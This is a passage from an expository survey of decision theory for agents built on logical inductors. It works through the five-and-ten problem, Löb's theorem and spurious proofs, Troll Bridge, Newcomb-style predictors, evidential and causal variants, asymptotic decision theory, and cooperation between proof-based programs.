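A different μ can make one particular sentence evidence for another. For example, if μ gives "b_1 and b_2 have the same truth value" much more weight than the other sentences that could settle b_2, learning b_1 makes b_2 likely. But Demski and Eisenstat don't show that any μ provides all of an inductor's learning guarantees.

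The prior does have one form of self-trust. As with any Bayesian, the expected value of a probability after the next update equals its current value. But a sentence of arithmetic about the prior's own probabilities is sampled like any other sentence. Under the symmetric μ, a new basic sentence expressing "φ has a probability above 40% today" gets probability 50% whether it is true or false, even when a program could calculate the answer.

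### Constraints that the prior might learn

Eisenstat's construction shows that a Bayesian can update on proofs and still settle on stable beliefs, but nobody has shown that such a Bayesian can also learn as much as an inductor. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel, 2018) tries to close this gap by replacing the fixed check for propositional consistency with checks that the prior can learn.

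Appel's version draws random programs as well as random sentences. Each program accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit. For example, a program might reject any list that contains both "program t outputs φ" and "not φ", which amounts to assuming that t's outputs are true. The prior drops a program if it runs out of time, rejects the sentences already announced, or rejects both φ and "not φ" as the next sentence. When the remaining programs disagree about φ, the prior chooses φ or "not φ" at random, weighted by the programs' probabilities, and drops the programs that reject the chosen sentence.

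If the announcements keep following a rule, programs that enforce it survive while those that conflict with it gradually disappear. The mathematician could then come to trust t on inputs nobody has checked, much as Hardy came to trust Ramanujan.

No computable prior extended in this way can both treat every announcement as true and give positive probability to the prover eventually announcing every theorem of Peano arithmetic. If it did, it would also give positive probability to the complete and consistent extensions of arithmetic, which is impossible. Appel also doubts that such priors can give positive probability to an infinite list of sentences, but argues that this needn't prevent trust. It may be enough that confidence in the next output of t rises each time one turns out to be true.

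Appel calls the claimed advantages "handwaving" and identifies two difficulties. First, a constraint that has worked so far may later reject both φ and "not φ", so the prior comes to expect that the constraint will eventually stop applying. Second, to compute the probability of φ, the program needs φ or its negation to appear within a known number of draws, but a mathematician who is good at predicting the prover's announcements may be confident that neither will appear for an astronomically long time. Appel did not resolve this conflict.

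## The five-and-ten problem and actions never taken

An agent that acts on a logical inductor's prices can take $5 instead of $10 every day forever, even though it is free to take either and its only goal is to get more money. Scott Garrabrant showed this in 2017. The agent's market correctly predicts what the agent will do. It is wrong only about what would happen if the agent did something else, and no trader can profit from that error.

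### Choosing five dollars for ever

On day n the agent chooses an action A_n, which is either 5 or 10, and its reward is U_n = A_n/10. Taking the $5 therefore gives a reward of 0.5, and taking the $10 gives 1. The agent follows this rule:

take the $5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and otherwise take the $10.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor, built much like the published one, with which the agent settles on the $5 instead of the better $10. One trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets that hold the expected reward at about 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and about 0 if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 never cost it anything.

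A trader can make a conditional bet out of ordinary shares. Let ψ be "the agent takes the $10" and φ be "the agent's reward is 1". Suppose ψ costs 4 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 0.2 cents, so the price of φ given ψ is 5 cents, when it should be a dollar. A trader can bet against this price by buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling a twentieth of a share of ψ. The sale brings in the 0.2 cents needed for the purchase, so the bet has no upfront cost.

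| What happens | Share of "φ and ψ" | Twentieth of a share of ψ, sold | Rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $10 and its reward is 1 | +100 cents | −5 cents | +95 cents |
| Agent takes the $10 and its reward is not 1 | 0 | −5 cents | −5 cents |
| Agent takes the $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival would win 95 cents if the agent took the $10. But the agent acts on the price that the rival is betting against, so it takes the $5 and the bet is void. The rich trader, which took the other side, loses nothing. Once the deductive process publishes the agent's action, the rich trader can bet its whole budget again. Garrabrant assumes this happens by the next day. If it takes longer, the trader can repeat this on a sparser set of days.

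The rival might try an unconditional bet instead. At these prices "ψ and not φ" costs 3.8 cents, and it is always false, so the rival could sell one share a day and keep the money. The rival's profit stays bounded only if the price of ψ falls towards zero, which provability induction requires anyway, since the agent never takes the $10. Suppose the prices of ψ and of "φ and ψ" both halve every day. The rival then earns less than 7.6 cents in total, while the price of φ given ψ stays at 5 cents. Selling more shares each day wouldn't help before the deductive process outputs the fact that taking the $10 gives a reward of 1, because in some plausible worlds the agent would take the $10 and get nothing, and the rival's possible losses would grow without limit.

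This worst case shows that the criterion allows such an inductor, but other inductors may well take the $10. The order in which the designer lists the traders affects which one starts out rich. That order is arbitrary, and it also influences the limiting prices of undecidable sentences.

### Prices given something false

Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about conditional prices gives no guarantee here, because the theory refutes "A_n = 10". Nobody has refuted it by day n, so the market can still quote a conditional price, but dividing by a small price magnifies any error. If ψ costs 4 cents and the price of "φ and ψ" is off by a tenth of a cent, the conditional price is off by 2.5 cents. If ψ costs only a tenth of a cent, the same error can move the conditional price from zero to a dollar.

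If the price of ψ were exactly zero, the agent would take the $10 under the 2016 convention for that case. The rich trader therefore has to keep the price of ψ slightly above zero.

Everyone agrees on the right answer to the counterpossible in this example, because ten dollars would still be ten dollars if the agent took them. It is less clear that such questions have right answers in general. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that there is no fact about what would follow if a program returned something it does not return. The paper criticizes functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its own decision algorithm had a different output. Answering this requires a graph of how changing the output would change other mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares said they didn't know how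 to construct one, and jessicata thinks the problem isn't well posed.

An agent that uses conditional prices doesn't need such a graph, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. But if jessicata is right, there may be no facts that would make its prices for untaken actions accurate or inaccurate, and we could judge those prices only by the choices they lead to.

Evidential decision theory compares conditional expectations, rating each action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that if a deterministic agent has an accurate enough description of its world, the actions it doesn't take have probability zero, so their ratings are undefined. Making the agent unsure of its own choice defines the ratings, but doesn't always make them useful. They imagine an agent that almost always takes an inferior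 action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, its circuits have malfunctioned and it should pay a large sum to have someone reset it, so the best action gets a low rating.

### Taking the other action now and then

Bets about the $10 stop being void if the agent sometimes takes it. Garrabrant's version of exploration uses a small number ε, such as 1%. The agent takes the $5 whenever its market's price for "A_n = 5" is below ε, and the $10 whenever its market's price for "A_n = 10" is below ε. Otherwise it compares expected rewards as before.

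This needs no outside source of randomness. If the agent prefers the $5, it takes the $10 exactly when the price of "A_n = 10" is below 1%, so that sentence behaves like χ. Its price ends up very close to 1%, no efficient trader can predict which side of 1% it will be on, and the agent takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred.

On those days, the rich trader loses 95 cents on each bet. If it makes one bet a day, a budget of $1,000 lasts about 105,000 days on average. After that, traders that value the $10 correctly can set the price, and the agent takes the $10 on all but about 1% of days. Giving extra money to traders that only keep the price of "A_n = 10" above 1% would not have the same effect, because a conditional bet is void whenever its condition turns out false, however high the condition's price was.

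The direct drawback of exploration is that the agent deliberately does what it believes to be worse. Here that costs only 5 cents a day on average. If the worse action destroyed a million dollars, exploration would cost an average of $10,000 per decision, and an agent that makes many decisions would soon do something disastrous.

Exploring less and less often reduces the loss from exploration but doesn't eliminate it. If the agent explores with probability 1/n on day n, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million days and never stops. If the probability is 1/n², the expected number of explorations over all time is less than two, and a trader with enough money can survive the losses they cause.

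Exploration also changes why the agent takes an action, much as the cosmic rays do. It fails in a different way when another reasoner predicts what the agent will do.

### When the agent can prove what it would get

Sam Eisenstat replied that the agent doesn't need to explore in this example if its inductor meets two extra conditions. Its prices must respect propositional logic exactly, and every sentence the deductive process has already proved must have a price of $1.

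Suppose the process has published "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1". The sentence "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" then has a price of exactly zero. If "A_n = 10" costs a billionth of a dollar, "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" must cost the same. The ratio of the two prices is 1 however small they are, so no amount of money can make the $10 look worthless, and the agent takes it. The published algorithm lacks this protection because it guarantees only that errors in the prices shrink.

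Eisenstat also stated the limit of his reply. Agents need logical induction mainly when they lack the computing power to prove what an action leads to and must generalise from experience. Suppose that instead of the $10, the agent can take a prize whose value depends on a long computation, and that similar computations have always produced prizes worth more than $5. If the agent can't finish the computation in time, it can't prove that the prize is worth taking. A rich trader can then price the prize as worthless, as before, and the bets against that trader are void.

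### An error or a taste for five dollars

Under a 2026 proposal, Garrabrant's agent strongly prefers $5 to $10, so it isn't making a mistake. A utility function that ranks $10 above $5 misdescribes the agent. The order of the traders determines which ideas have the most influence at the start, and the proposal treats a lasting bias from that order as part of what we mean by a preference. A designer who wants the agent to have a different preference can list the traders in a different order.

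An agent that always takes the $5 behaves exactly like one that prefers it, so the agent's choices alone can't show that it doesn't. A better test is what the agent does when it learns more. Suppose its inductor meets Eisenstat's conditions and the deductive process publishes that taking the $10 gives a reward of 1. The agent then switches to the $10, although the traders are in the same order as before. An agent that preferred the $5 would still take it after learning what the $10 was worth. The agent's goal was therefore to maximise U_n all along, and it took the $5 because the rich trader had given it a false belief.

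The proposal allows for a bias to be overcome. If a preference caused prediction errors inside the inductor, some wealthy trader would be pushing up the probability of taking the $10, and it might eventually win. But there are no such errors here, because the market predicts that the agent will take the $5, and it does. The only wrong prices are those of bets that are always void. Exploration turns these mispricings into real losses, the rich trader goes broke, and the supposed preference disappears without any change in the order.

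The proposal is right that the logical induction criterion does not rule out always taking the $5. Anyone who calls this an error therefore has to appeal to the agent's utility function.

### Löb's theorem and the same mistake in proofs

The five-and-ten problem also arises for agents that use proofs instead of prices. Suppose an agent looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic of the claim S, "if I take the $5, I get five dollars, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. Peano arithmetic proves S, even though S looks absurd.

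The proof uses Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves S, then S is true", then by the theorem it also proves S. Peano arithmetic therefore proves this statement of trust only for sentences that it proves anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this type can prove its own consistency. Suppose arithmetic proved the statement of trust but not S. Then arithmetic together with "not S" would be consistent. With the statement of trust, this larger theory could prove that arithmetic doesn't prove S, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and Gödel's result rules that out.

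Now suppose arithmetic proves S. The agent then takes the $5 and gets five dollars, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if S is provable, it is true. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem arithmetic proves S, and the agent takes the $5.

Decision theorists call this a spurious proof. The usual protection is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. A consistent theory then can't prove that the agent won't take an action, so no such proof can make the action look bad. Exploration similarly protects an agent that uses prices by keeping it from becoming too certain of what it will do.

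### The troll under the bridge

Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads to a bad argument that uses Löb's theorem. Abram Demski describes it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets +10 for getting across a bridge, 0 for staying away, and −10 if a troll destroys the bridge. The troll does so if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, and the troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

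The agent searches for proofs of the form "if I take action a, my payoff is u", and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. This avoids the spurious proof about the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves S and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
2. The agent's program lets it cross only if arithmetic also proves some better payoff for crossing, either 0 or +10. The payoff can't have two values, so arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
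3. Arithmetic then also proves "if the agent crosses, its payoff is +10", because the condition is false. The agent's program crosses when such a proof exists, and arithmetic can check this. Arithmetic therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is −10. So if arithmetic proves S, then S is true.
5. Arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.
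6. The agent finds the proof of S and a proof that staying away pays 0. Unless arithmetic is inconsistent, it finds no proof of anything better, so it stays away.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the troll would not have destroyed the bridge. The agent's refusal to cross isn't strange in itself, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have collapsed. The agent reasons as if deciding to cross could make arithmetic inconsistent.

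### Agents that refuse to cross

The problem also arises in Demski's version, where the agent weighs risks instead of insisting on proof. This agent assigns probability zero to everything that its logic refutes. It normally takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and does not cross if there is a tie. It also has a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

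Suppose again that the agent's logic proves that crossing gives −10. Crossing then has a lower expected payoff than staying away, so the agent can cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll destroys the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the logic therefore proves that crossing gives −10.

An agent that put the risk of collapse at 1% should expect 0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 10 = 9.8 from crossing. This agent expects −10 because it is certain that a collapse would follow if it crossed. For the same reason, it would still refuse to cross if a collapse reduced its utility by only 0.000001.

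Changing the details of the agent's program doesn't help much, because the troll can change what it counts as a bad reason for crossing. For example, if the agent crosses when its options are tied, the troll counts a tie as a bad reason too and destroys the bridge.

| Agent | What counts as a bad reason to cross | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest payoff it can prove | Its logic is inconsistent | Refuses |
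| Compares expected payoffs, with a chicken rule | The chicken rule made it cross | Refuses |
| Also explores at random and learns over many rounds | Exploration, or an inconsistent logic | Refuses once it has the proof |
| Uses a logical inductor and explores | Exploration, or an inconsistent logic | Crosses for a time, then refuses, according to Demski |
| Learns by trial and error, without logic | Exploration | Can keep crossing if it starts out confident |

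The agent with the logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 on each normal crossing, before it notices the proof and stops. Demski leaves out the derivation for this case, so this result is less certain than the others. One sceptic asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money bet that crossing was good. That trader would lose its money in an inductor that prices a sentence at a dollar as soon as a proof appears. This pricing rule is one of the conditions Eisenstat used to save the agent from the five-and-ten problem, where trusting a proved implication leads it to take the $10. Here, the same trust keeps the agent from crossing a safe bridge.

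Another objection is that a bounded agent can find only finitely many proofs, while Löb's theorem is about everything that Peano arithmetic can prove. Demski says the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A complete proof would have to show that the argument still works when "provable" means "provable within the agent's limits".

### Whether refusing is a mistake

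One reader's paraphrase makes the agent's reasoning sound sensible. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and so proved that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would collapse and the agent should not cross. Demski accepts the paraphrase and agrees that the reasoning isn't obviously wrong.

He objects that it is circular. He imagines a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only weak players endanger their queens and that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. In the discussion, Demski concedes that a surprising move can be fair evidence that one is playing badly that day. The inference becomes unreasonable when the only thing wrong with the move is that she would play badly after it, and her only reason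 to expect bad play is that the move is wrong.

Demski thinks the charge of circular reasoning is much stronger against the agent that weighs risks than against the one that acts only on proofs. The proof-based agent has an independent reason to stay away, because it can never prove that the bridge is safe. The agent that weighs risks could cross as a calculated risk, and only the circular argument makes it certain of disaster.

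Defenders of proof-based agents reply that the agent is right about itself, because anyone who knew its program and saw it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect a collapse. Another reader accepts this as an observer's prediction but thinks the agent shouldn't use it to decide. Demski's comparison with the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory, supports that view. In the problem, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, though refusing doesn't remove it. Similarly, staying off the bridge can't make arithmetic consistent.

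The agent might try to stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. But the proof is short and an inductor's early prices are unreliable, so an agent that stops early enough to miss the proof may not have learned much else. The agent would also need a way to tell harmful reasoning from useful reasoning in advance.

Demski prefers to let agents learn from experience what their actions lead to, even where this conflicts with an implication they could prove. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would then expect to cross the next one safely. This solves Troll Bridge, but it gives up the respect for proofs that Eisenstat's answer to the five-and-ten problem depends on. The agent also needs a record of safe crossings, and if it crosses just to start one, the troll counts that as exploration and destroys the bridge.

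## Being predicted by an equally strong reasoner

An agent that explores can learn how its reward depends on its actions, but it can't learn in the same way how its reward depends on what others expect it to do. In an example from Scott Garrabrant, the agent loses about nine tenths of the reward it could get because of this, even though the only predictor is the agent's own market.

### A reward for being expected to take five dollars

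On day n the agent again chooses A_n, which is either 5 or 10, but its reward is now

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

Taking the $10 instead of the $5 adds 0.005 to the reward, while raising the price of "the agent takes the $5" from zero to a dollar adds 0.100. If the agent always takes the $10 and its market correctly prices that sentence at zero, the reward is (10 + 0)/1000 = 0.010. If it always takes the $5 and its market correctly prices the sentence at a dollar, the reward is (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105.

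This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a small sum in an open one. The predictor is usually almost never wrong, but in Garrabrant's version it predicts the agent exactly as well as the agent predicts itself, because it uses the agent's own prices.

Suppose the agent explores on 1% of days. These are its rewards for each action:

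| What the agent usually takes | Price of "takes the $5" | Reward for the $5 | Reward for the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $5 | 99 cents | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| The $10 | 1 cent | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Suppose the agent starts by usually taking the $5. Its market can't predict which days are exploration days, so the price is still 99 cents when the agent explores and takes the $10. The agent gets a reward of 0.109 instead of 0.104. The market learns that, at any price p, taking $a gives a reward of (a + 100p)/1000. The agent can look up p, and the $10 is better by 0.005 whatever p is, so it switches to the $10. The price then falls to 1 cent, which lowers the reward for each action by 0.098.

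An agent that never explored might do better by accident. The rich trader from the five-and-ten problem could keep the $10 looking worthless, so the agent would take the $5 every day, the market would expect it to, and the reward would be 0.105. Exploration is meant to bankrupt such traders, so it also prevents this accidental gain.

If the predictor foresaw the exploration, the agent would learn to take the $5, because an exploratory $10 would bring 0.010 and an exploratory $5 would bring 0.105. The predictor wouldn't need to be very good. If it foresees a fraction q of the exploratory actions and otherwise expects the usual one, an agent that usually takes the $5 gets about (110 − 100q)/1000 on average when it explores by taking the $10. That is less than 0.105 when q exceeds 5%. But the agent's own market predicts essentially none of the exploratory actions.

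### How defection spreads

The same mechanism destroys cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. The opponent tries to imitate the agent but has only about as much computing power, so it cooperates with probability q, the probability it assigns to "the agent cooperates".

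If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the agent's average payoff is 3q dollars for cooperating and 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1 dollars for defecting. When q is 99%, the agent averages $2.97 by cooperating. On the rare days when it explores and defects, the opponent doesn't predict it, and the agent averages $3.97. The agent learns that defecting is worth an extra dollar and begins to defect on ordinary days too. The opponent learns this and lowers q. When q reaches 1%, the agent averages $1.03 by defecting and would average $0.03 by cooperating.

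This agent compares two actions on the same day, when the opponent's forecast is the same for both, so it doesn't notice that it earned more while it was cooperating. It would notice if it compared its income over long periods.

### A causal and an evidential agent

Causal decision theory, unlike evidential decision theory, rates an action only by what it would cause. In most accounts of Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent leaves the small sum because leaving it is evidence that the closed box is full. A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what the closed box already contains.

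Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a simple agent of each type from a logical inductor, and they use the pair as a baseline for better proposals. Both agents explore when a sentence S_n is true, where S_n states that its own price on day n is below a small number ε. On those days the agent takes whichever action it least expects of itself while exploring. On other days the agents use different conditional expectations:

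- LIEDT, the evidential agent, takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a).
- LICDT, the causal agent, takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

LICDT therefore rates an action by what happens when it takes that action while exploring. This treats exploration like a randomized trial, which is supposed to break any link between the agent's reasons for acting and the rest of the world.

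Abram Demski showed that neither agent behaves as its name suggests. LIEDT takes both sums in Newcomb's problem when the predictor uses the agent's own prices, by the argument in the table above. Demski says both agents leave the small sum when the predictor is perfect.

LICDT gives in to a blackmailer whom a causal agent should ignore. Suppose a disaster that costs 2 happens on 1% of days, and a researcher can predict both the disaster and the agent. The researcher sends a letter asking for a payment of 1 if either the disaster is happening or the agent would pay, but not both. Paying can't prevent the disaster. But when LICDT explores after getting a letter, it finds that there is never a disaster when it pays and always one when it refuses. It therefore expects to lose 1 by paying and 2 by refusing, so it pays. An agent with this policy gets a letter on every day without a disaster and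 loses 1.01 a day on average, compared with 0.02 for an agent that always refuses.

Demski later noticed that a different method of exploration makes both agents refuse, but for what he called a "bonkers" reason. Under this method, an agent that is too sure it will take an action takes a different one. If disasters are much rarer than exploration, most letters would arrive because the agent was going to pay. An agent that sees a letter becomes almost certain that it will pay, so it refuses.

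The same exploration rule costs the agent money in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. The agent sees a full box only if it is about to take that box alone, so seeing one makes it more certain than the rule allows that it will do so. The rule then makes it take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, and after finitely many full boxes the agent sees only empty ones.

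### When the two agents agree

According to Demski, LIEDT and LICDT are similar because a logical inductor learns its own policy. Once the agent knows that it takes the $10 on 99% of days, taking it today gives the agent no new information about a predictor that knows the same thing. Richard Jeffrey had proposed a related condition, ratifiability, to bring evidential decision theory closer to causal decision theory. An action is ratifiable if it still looks best after you learn that you have chosen it.

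Demski derives a rule from this, which he calls the law of logical causality. If conditioning on an event changes the probability an agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of that action. For example, learning that a perfect predictor has forecast that it will take the $10 can raise an agent's probability of doing so from 1% to 100%, so the agent must treat the forecast as an effect of its action, even though the predictor made it earlier. An equal predictor's forecast does not change this probability, because the agent already knows the price. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent that knows its own decision learns nothing about that decision from the lesion, so it can treat the lesion as a cause.

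In Troll Bridge, the agent's probability of crossing depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, so the law makes the agent treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of crossing. Demski agrees that this leads to a bad result.

Demski expects causal and evidential agents to agree if they know their own policies, obey the law, and face an environment that responds to an action the same way whether or not it was exploratory. Troll Bridge violates the last condition. The general claim is informal so far. Demski proves agreement only when the reward is a fixed function of the action and no two actions have the same reward. In that case, both agents eventually learn the correct ranking of the actions by exploring, and both take the best one.

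He also conjectures that, with suitable inductors, the agents can settle on the same mixtures of actions when the reward depends continuously on the action taken and on the prices the agent's own market assigns to its actions, as it does in Garrabrant's example.

### Training on what earlier agents did

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes giving each trader a possible action as an extra input. To judge the $10, the agent asks the traders to bet on what the world will be like if it takes the $10, and sets prices from their bets. It does the same for the $5 and compares the results. A trader's wealth depends on its record with the agents of earlier days, which Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* calls "logically previous" agents. For each of those days, the program gives the trader the action the earlier agent actually took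 and scores its bets on what happened.

Because the action is an input rather than a condition, the agent no longer has to divide by the price of an unlikely sentence. But the scores still cover only actions that earlier agents took. If every earlier agent took the $5, a trader could predict that the $10 is worthless without ever losing money, like the rich trader with its void bets. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline and says it probably has this problem.

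It also doesn't obviously help against an equal predictor. If some earlier agents took the $10, the price that determined their reward was the same as if they had taken the $5, so they have the same advantage of 0.005 in the record.

### Comparing whole strategies

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016, compares strategies instead of actions. It evaluates each strategy by the utility the agent would get if the rest of the world were dealing with that strategy.

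*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes the theory's two algorithms. One starts from an embedder, a function that takes a strategy and returns the reward it would get. The agent works out the expected reward of each strategy on a list and copies the best. In Garrabrant's example, the embedder can put the strategy in both places where the agent appears, the choice and the prediction. "Always take the $5" then gets 0.105 and "always take the $10" gets 0.010, so the agent copies the first strategy and doesn't need to explore.

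The other algorithm has to find the right embedder in a finite list. It keeps every embedder that passes a reality check: when applied to the agent itself, the embedder must give the reward the agent actually expects. Among those, it chooses the one that predicts the highest reward. If the agent acts on an embedder and gets less than it predicted, that embedder should start to fail the check.

ADT can fail in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves gets 0.8, one who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and both get 0 if they crash. Suppose an ADT agent plays a copy of itself. One possible embedder models the opponent as responding to whatever strategy we plug in. The opponent would swerve against "always go straight", so the embedder assigns that strategy a payoff of 1. The embedder also passes ADT's reality check, because it describes reality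 correctly when we plug in the agent itself. The agent therefore relies on it and goes straight. The copy does the same, and they crash. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* attributes the failure to the reality check, which tests the agent itself when it should test the strategy that the agent ends up choosing.

A 2018 revision of the theory avoids this crash by letting embedders respond only to actions. An agent that always goes straight is then treated as the strategy "always go straight". The embedder predicts a reward of 1 for it, but it gets 0, so the embedder fails the check. The original theorem about ADT's performance had already required embedders to treat programs with the same behaviour alike, so it did not apply to Chicken. The theorem's proof was also wrong. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for making the same move as an opponent that copies its probabilities. Two constant strategies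 each get 1, but an agent that finds them equally good may mix them evenly and average only 0.5.

The revised agent still does badly in Chicken, for a subtler reason. Consider two embedders:

- The copy embedder gives both drivers the strategy we plug in. Its best strategy is to swerve at random 90% of the time, which gets 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.81.
- The delusion embedder gives our driver the strategy, while the opponent remains the real agent. If that agent swerves 90% of the time, going straight promises 0.9.

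The predicted reward is higher under the delusion embedder at first, so the agent starts to use it and go straight. The more often it does so, the less often the opponent swerves, and the two predicted rewards become equal at 0.81 when the agent uses the delusion embedder 10% of the time. But the opponent runs the same program on the same prices, so both drivers use the delusion embedder on the same days and crash. Their average reward is 0.9 · 0.81, or 0.729.

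*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* adds a filter against this. The reward an embedder assigns to its chosen strategy must match the reward it predicts for the agent, given that the agent acts on that embedder. The delusion embedder assigns 0.81 to going straight, but on the days when the agent uses it to go straight, the opponent does too and the reward is 0, so the filter rejects it. If the list contains an accurate embedder that passes both tests, and the agent learns the relevant rewards on average, the agent's average shortfall compared with always acting on that embedder tends to zero.

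In Garrabrant's example, this filter seems to remove the benefit of ADT. Suppose the list also contains an embedder that changes only the choice and leaves the market's price p as it is. It predicts (10 + 100p)/1000 for taking the $10, which is exactly what the agent gets, so it always passes the filter. When the agent almost always takes the $5, this prediction is close to 0.110, which is higher than the 0.105 predicted for the $5, so the agent switches to the $10. The embedder that led the agent to take the $5 now fails the filter, because it still predicts 0.105 although an agent that takes the $5 when p is 50 cents gets only 0.055. The agent ends up taking the $10 on nearly all days, as LIEDT does.

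A commenter on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* points out that the inductor's own expectations for each action always form an embedder that passes both tests. The commenter knows of no case where the filtered theory does better than the simple inductor agents.

ADT also needs a finite list because of its optimism. Suppose an infinite list of embedders describes a button, and the nth embedder predicts that pressing it will give n electric shocks and then a reward forever. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder still predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. Letting the list grow slowly might help, but nobody has shown that an accurate embedder would then reliably pass the reality check.

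### Inductors that play one another

*Logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria kinda* argues that agents built on logical inductors of similar strength converge to a correlated equilibrium when they play a game repeatedly. In such an equilibrium, the players act as if a referee had picked a combination of moves at random and told each player only their own move, and no player could gain by disobeying while the others obeyed.

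The proof adapts a 1997 result about players who make calibrated forecasts. Whenever a player swerves in Chicken, swerving is the best response to that player's forecast of the opponent, except during exploration, which becomes rare enough not to matter. Swerving is therefore also the best response to the average of those forecasts. Because the forecasts are calibrated, this average matches the opponent's actual moves on the days the player swerves. The same reasoning applies to every other move and player.

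The argument assumes that, in the limit, a player's forecast of the others doesn't depend on the player's own move. A commenter asked whether anyone had proved this for any non-trivial case, such as identical players, and nobody replied.

The assumption fails when one player is much stronger. Suppose that each day a weak player and a strong opponent choose heads or tails. The weak player gets a dollar if their choices differ, a cent if both choose heads, and nothing if both choose tails. In equilibrium, the weak player chooses each side about half the time. But the opponent can predict every choice the weak player makes except when it explores, so the weak player's best option is to choose heads and get a cent a day.

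Even between equals, the result doesn't establish which equilibrium the players reach. *logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria kinda* sketches a game of Chicken in which a rich trader makes swerving look bad to the first player on even days, and another does the same to the second player on odd days. Each player learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern can continue after the traders run out of money, because a player crashes if it explores by going straight on a day when the other goes straight. With the payoffs above, each player averages 0.9. The alternation is a correlated equilibrium, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium of a single round, where the players would have to choose independently.

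In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. If forecasts are independent, both inductors must end up defecting.

Programs that read each other's code and reason by proof can do better. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. If it is provable in arithmetic that two FairBots cooperate with each other, each finds the proof and cooperates. This implication is itself provable in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem it is provable that they cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that everything provable in arithmetic about the two programs is true.

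Levine suggests using a logical inductor when a program needs some degree of confidence in its opponent before it has a proof. His open problem on cooperation, however, is about proofs. A version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length cooperates with its copy once that length is large enough, and the problem is to find how large it must be. The answer depends on how much longer the shortest proof of a sentence can be than the proof that the sentence is true if provable.

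## Choosing as if a known fact were still unknown

If the predictor foresaw exploration, Garrabrant's agent would learn to take the $5. But even a very strong predictor doesn't help if the agent knows a relevant fact that the predictor does not. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) describes a problem in which an agent that acts on its knowledge of a random bit gets less than a fifth of the average reward it could get.

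### A bit that the predictor does not know

On day n a fair coin sets a bit b_n to 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit, and the predictor gives each value a probability of 50%. The agent again chooses A_n, which is 5 or 10, and its reward is

U_n = (A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000,

where Q_n stands for the predictor's probabilities. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of up to 0.100, depending on how likely the predictor thinks it is that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus.

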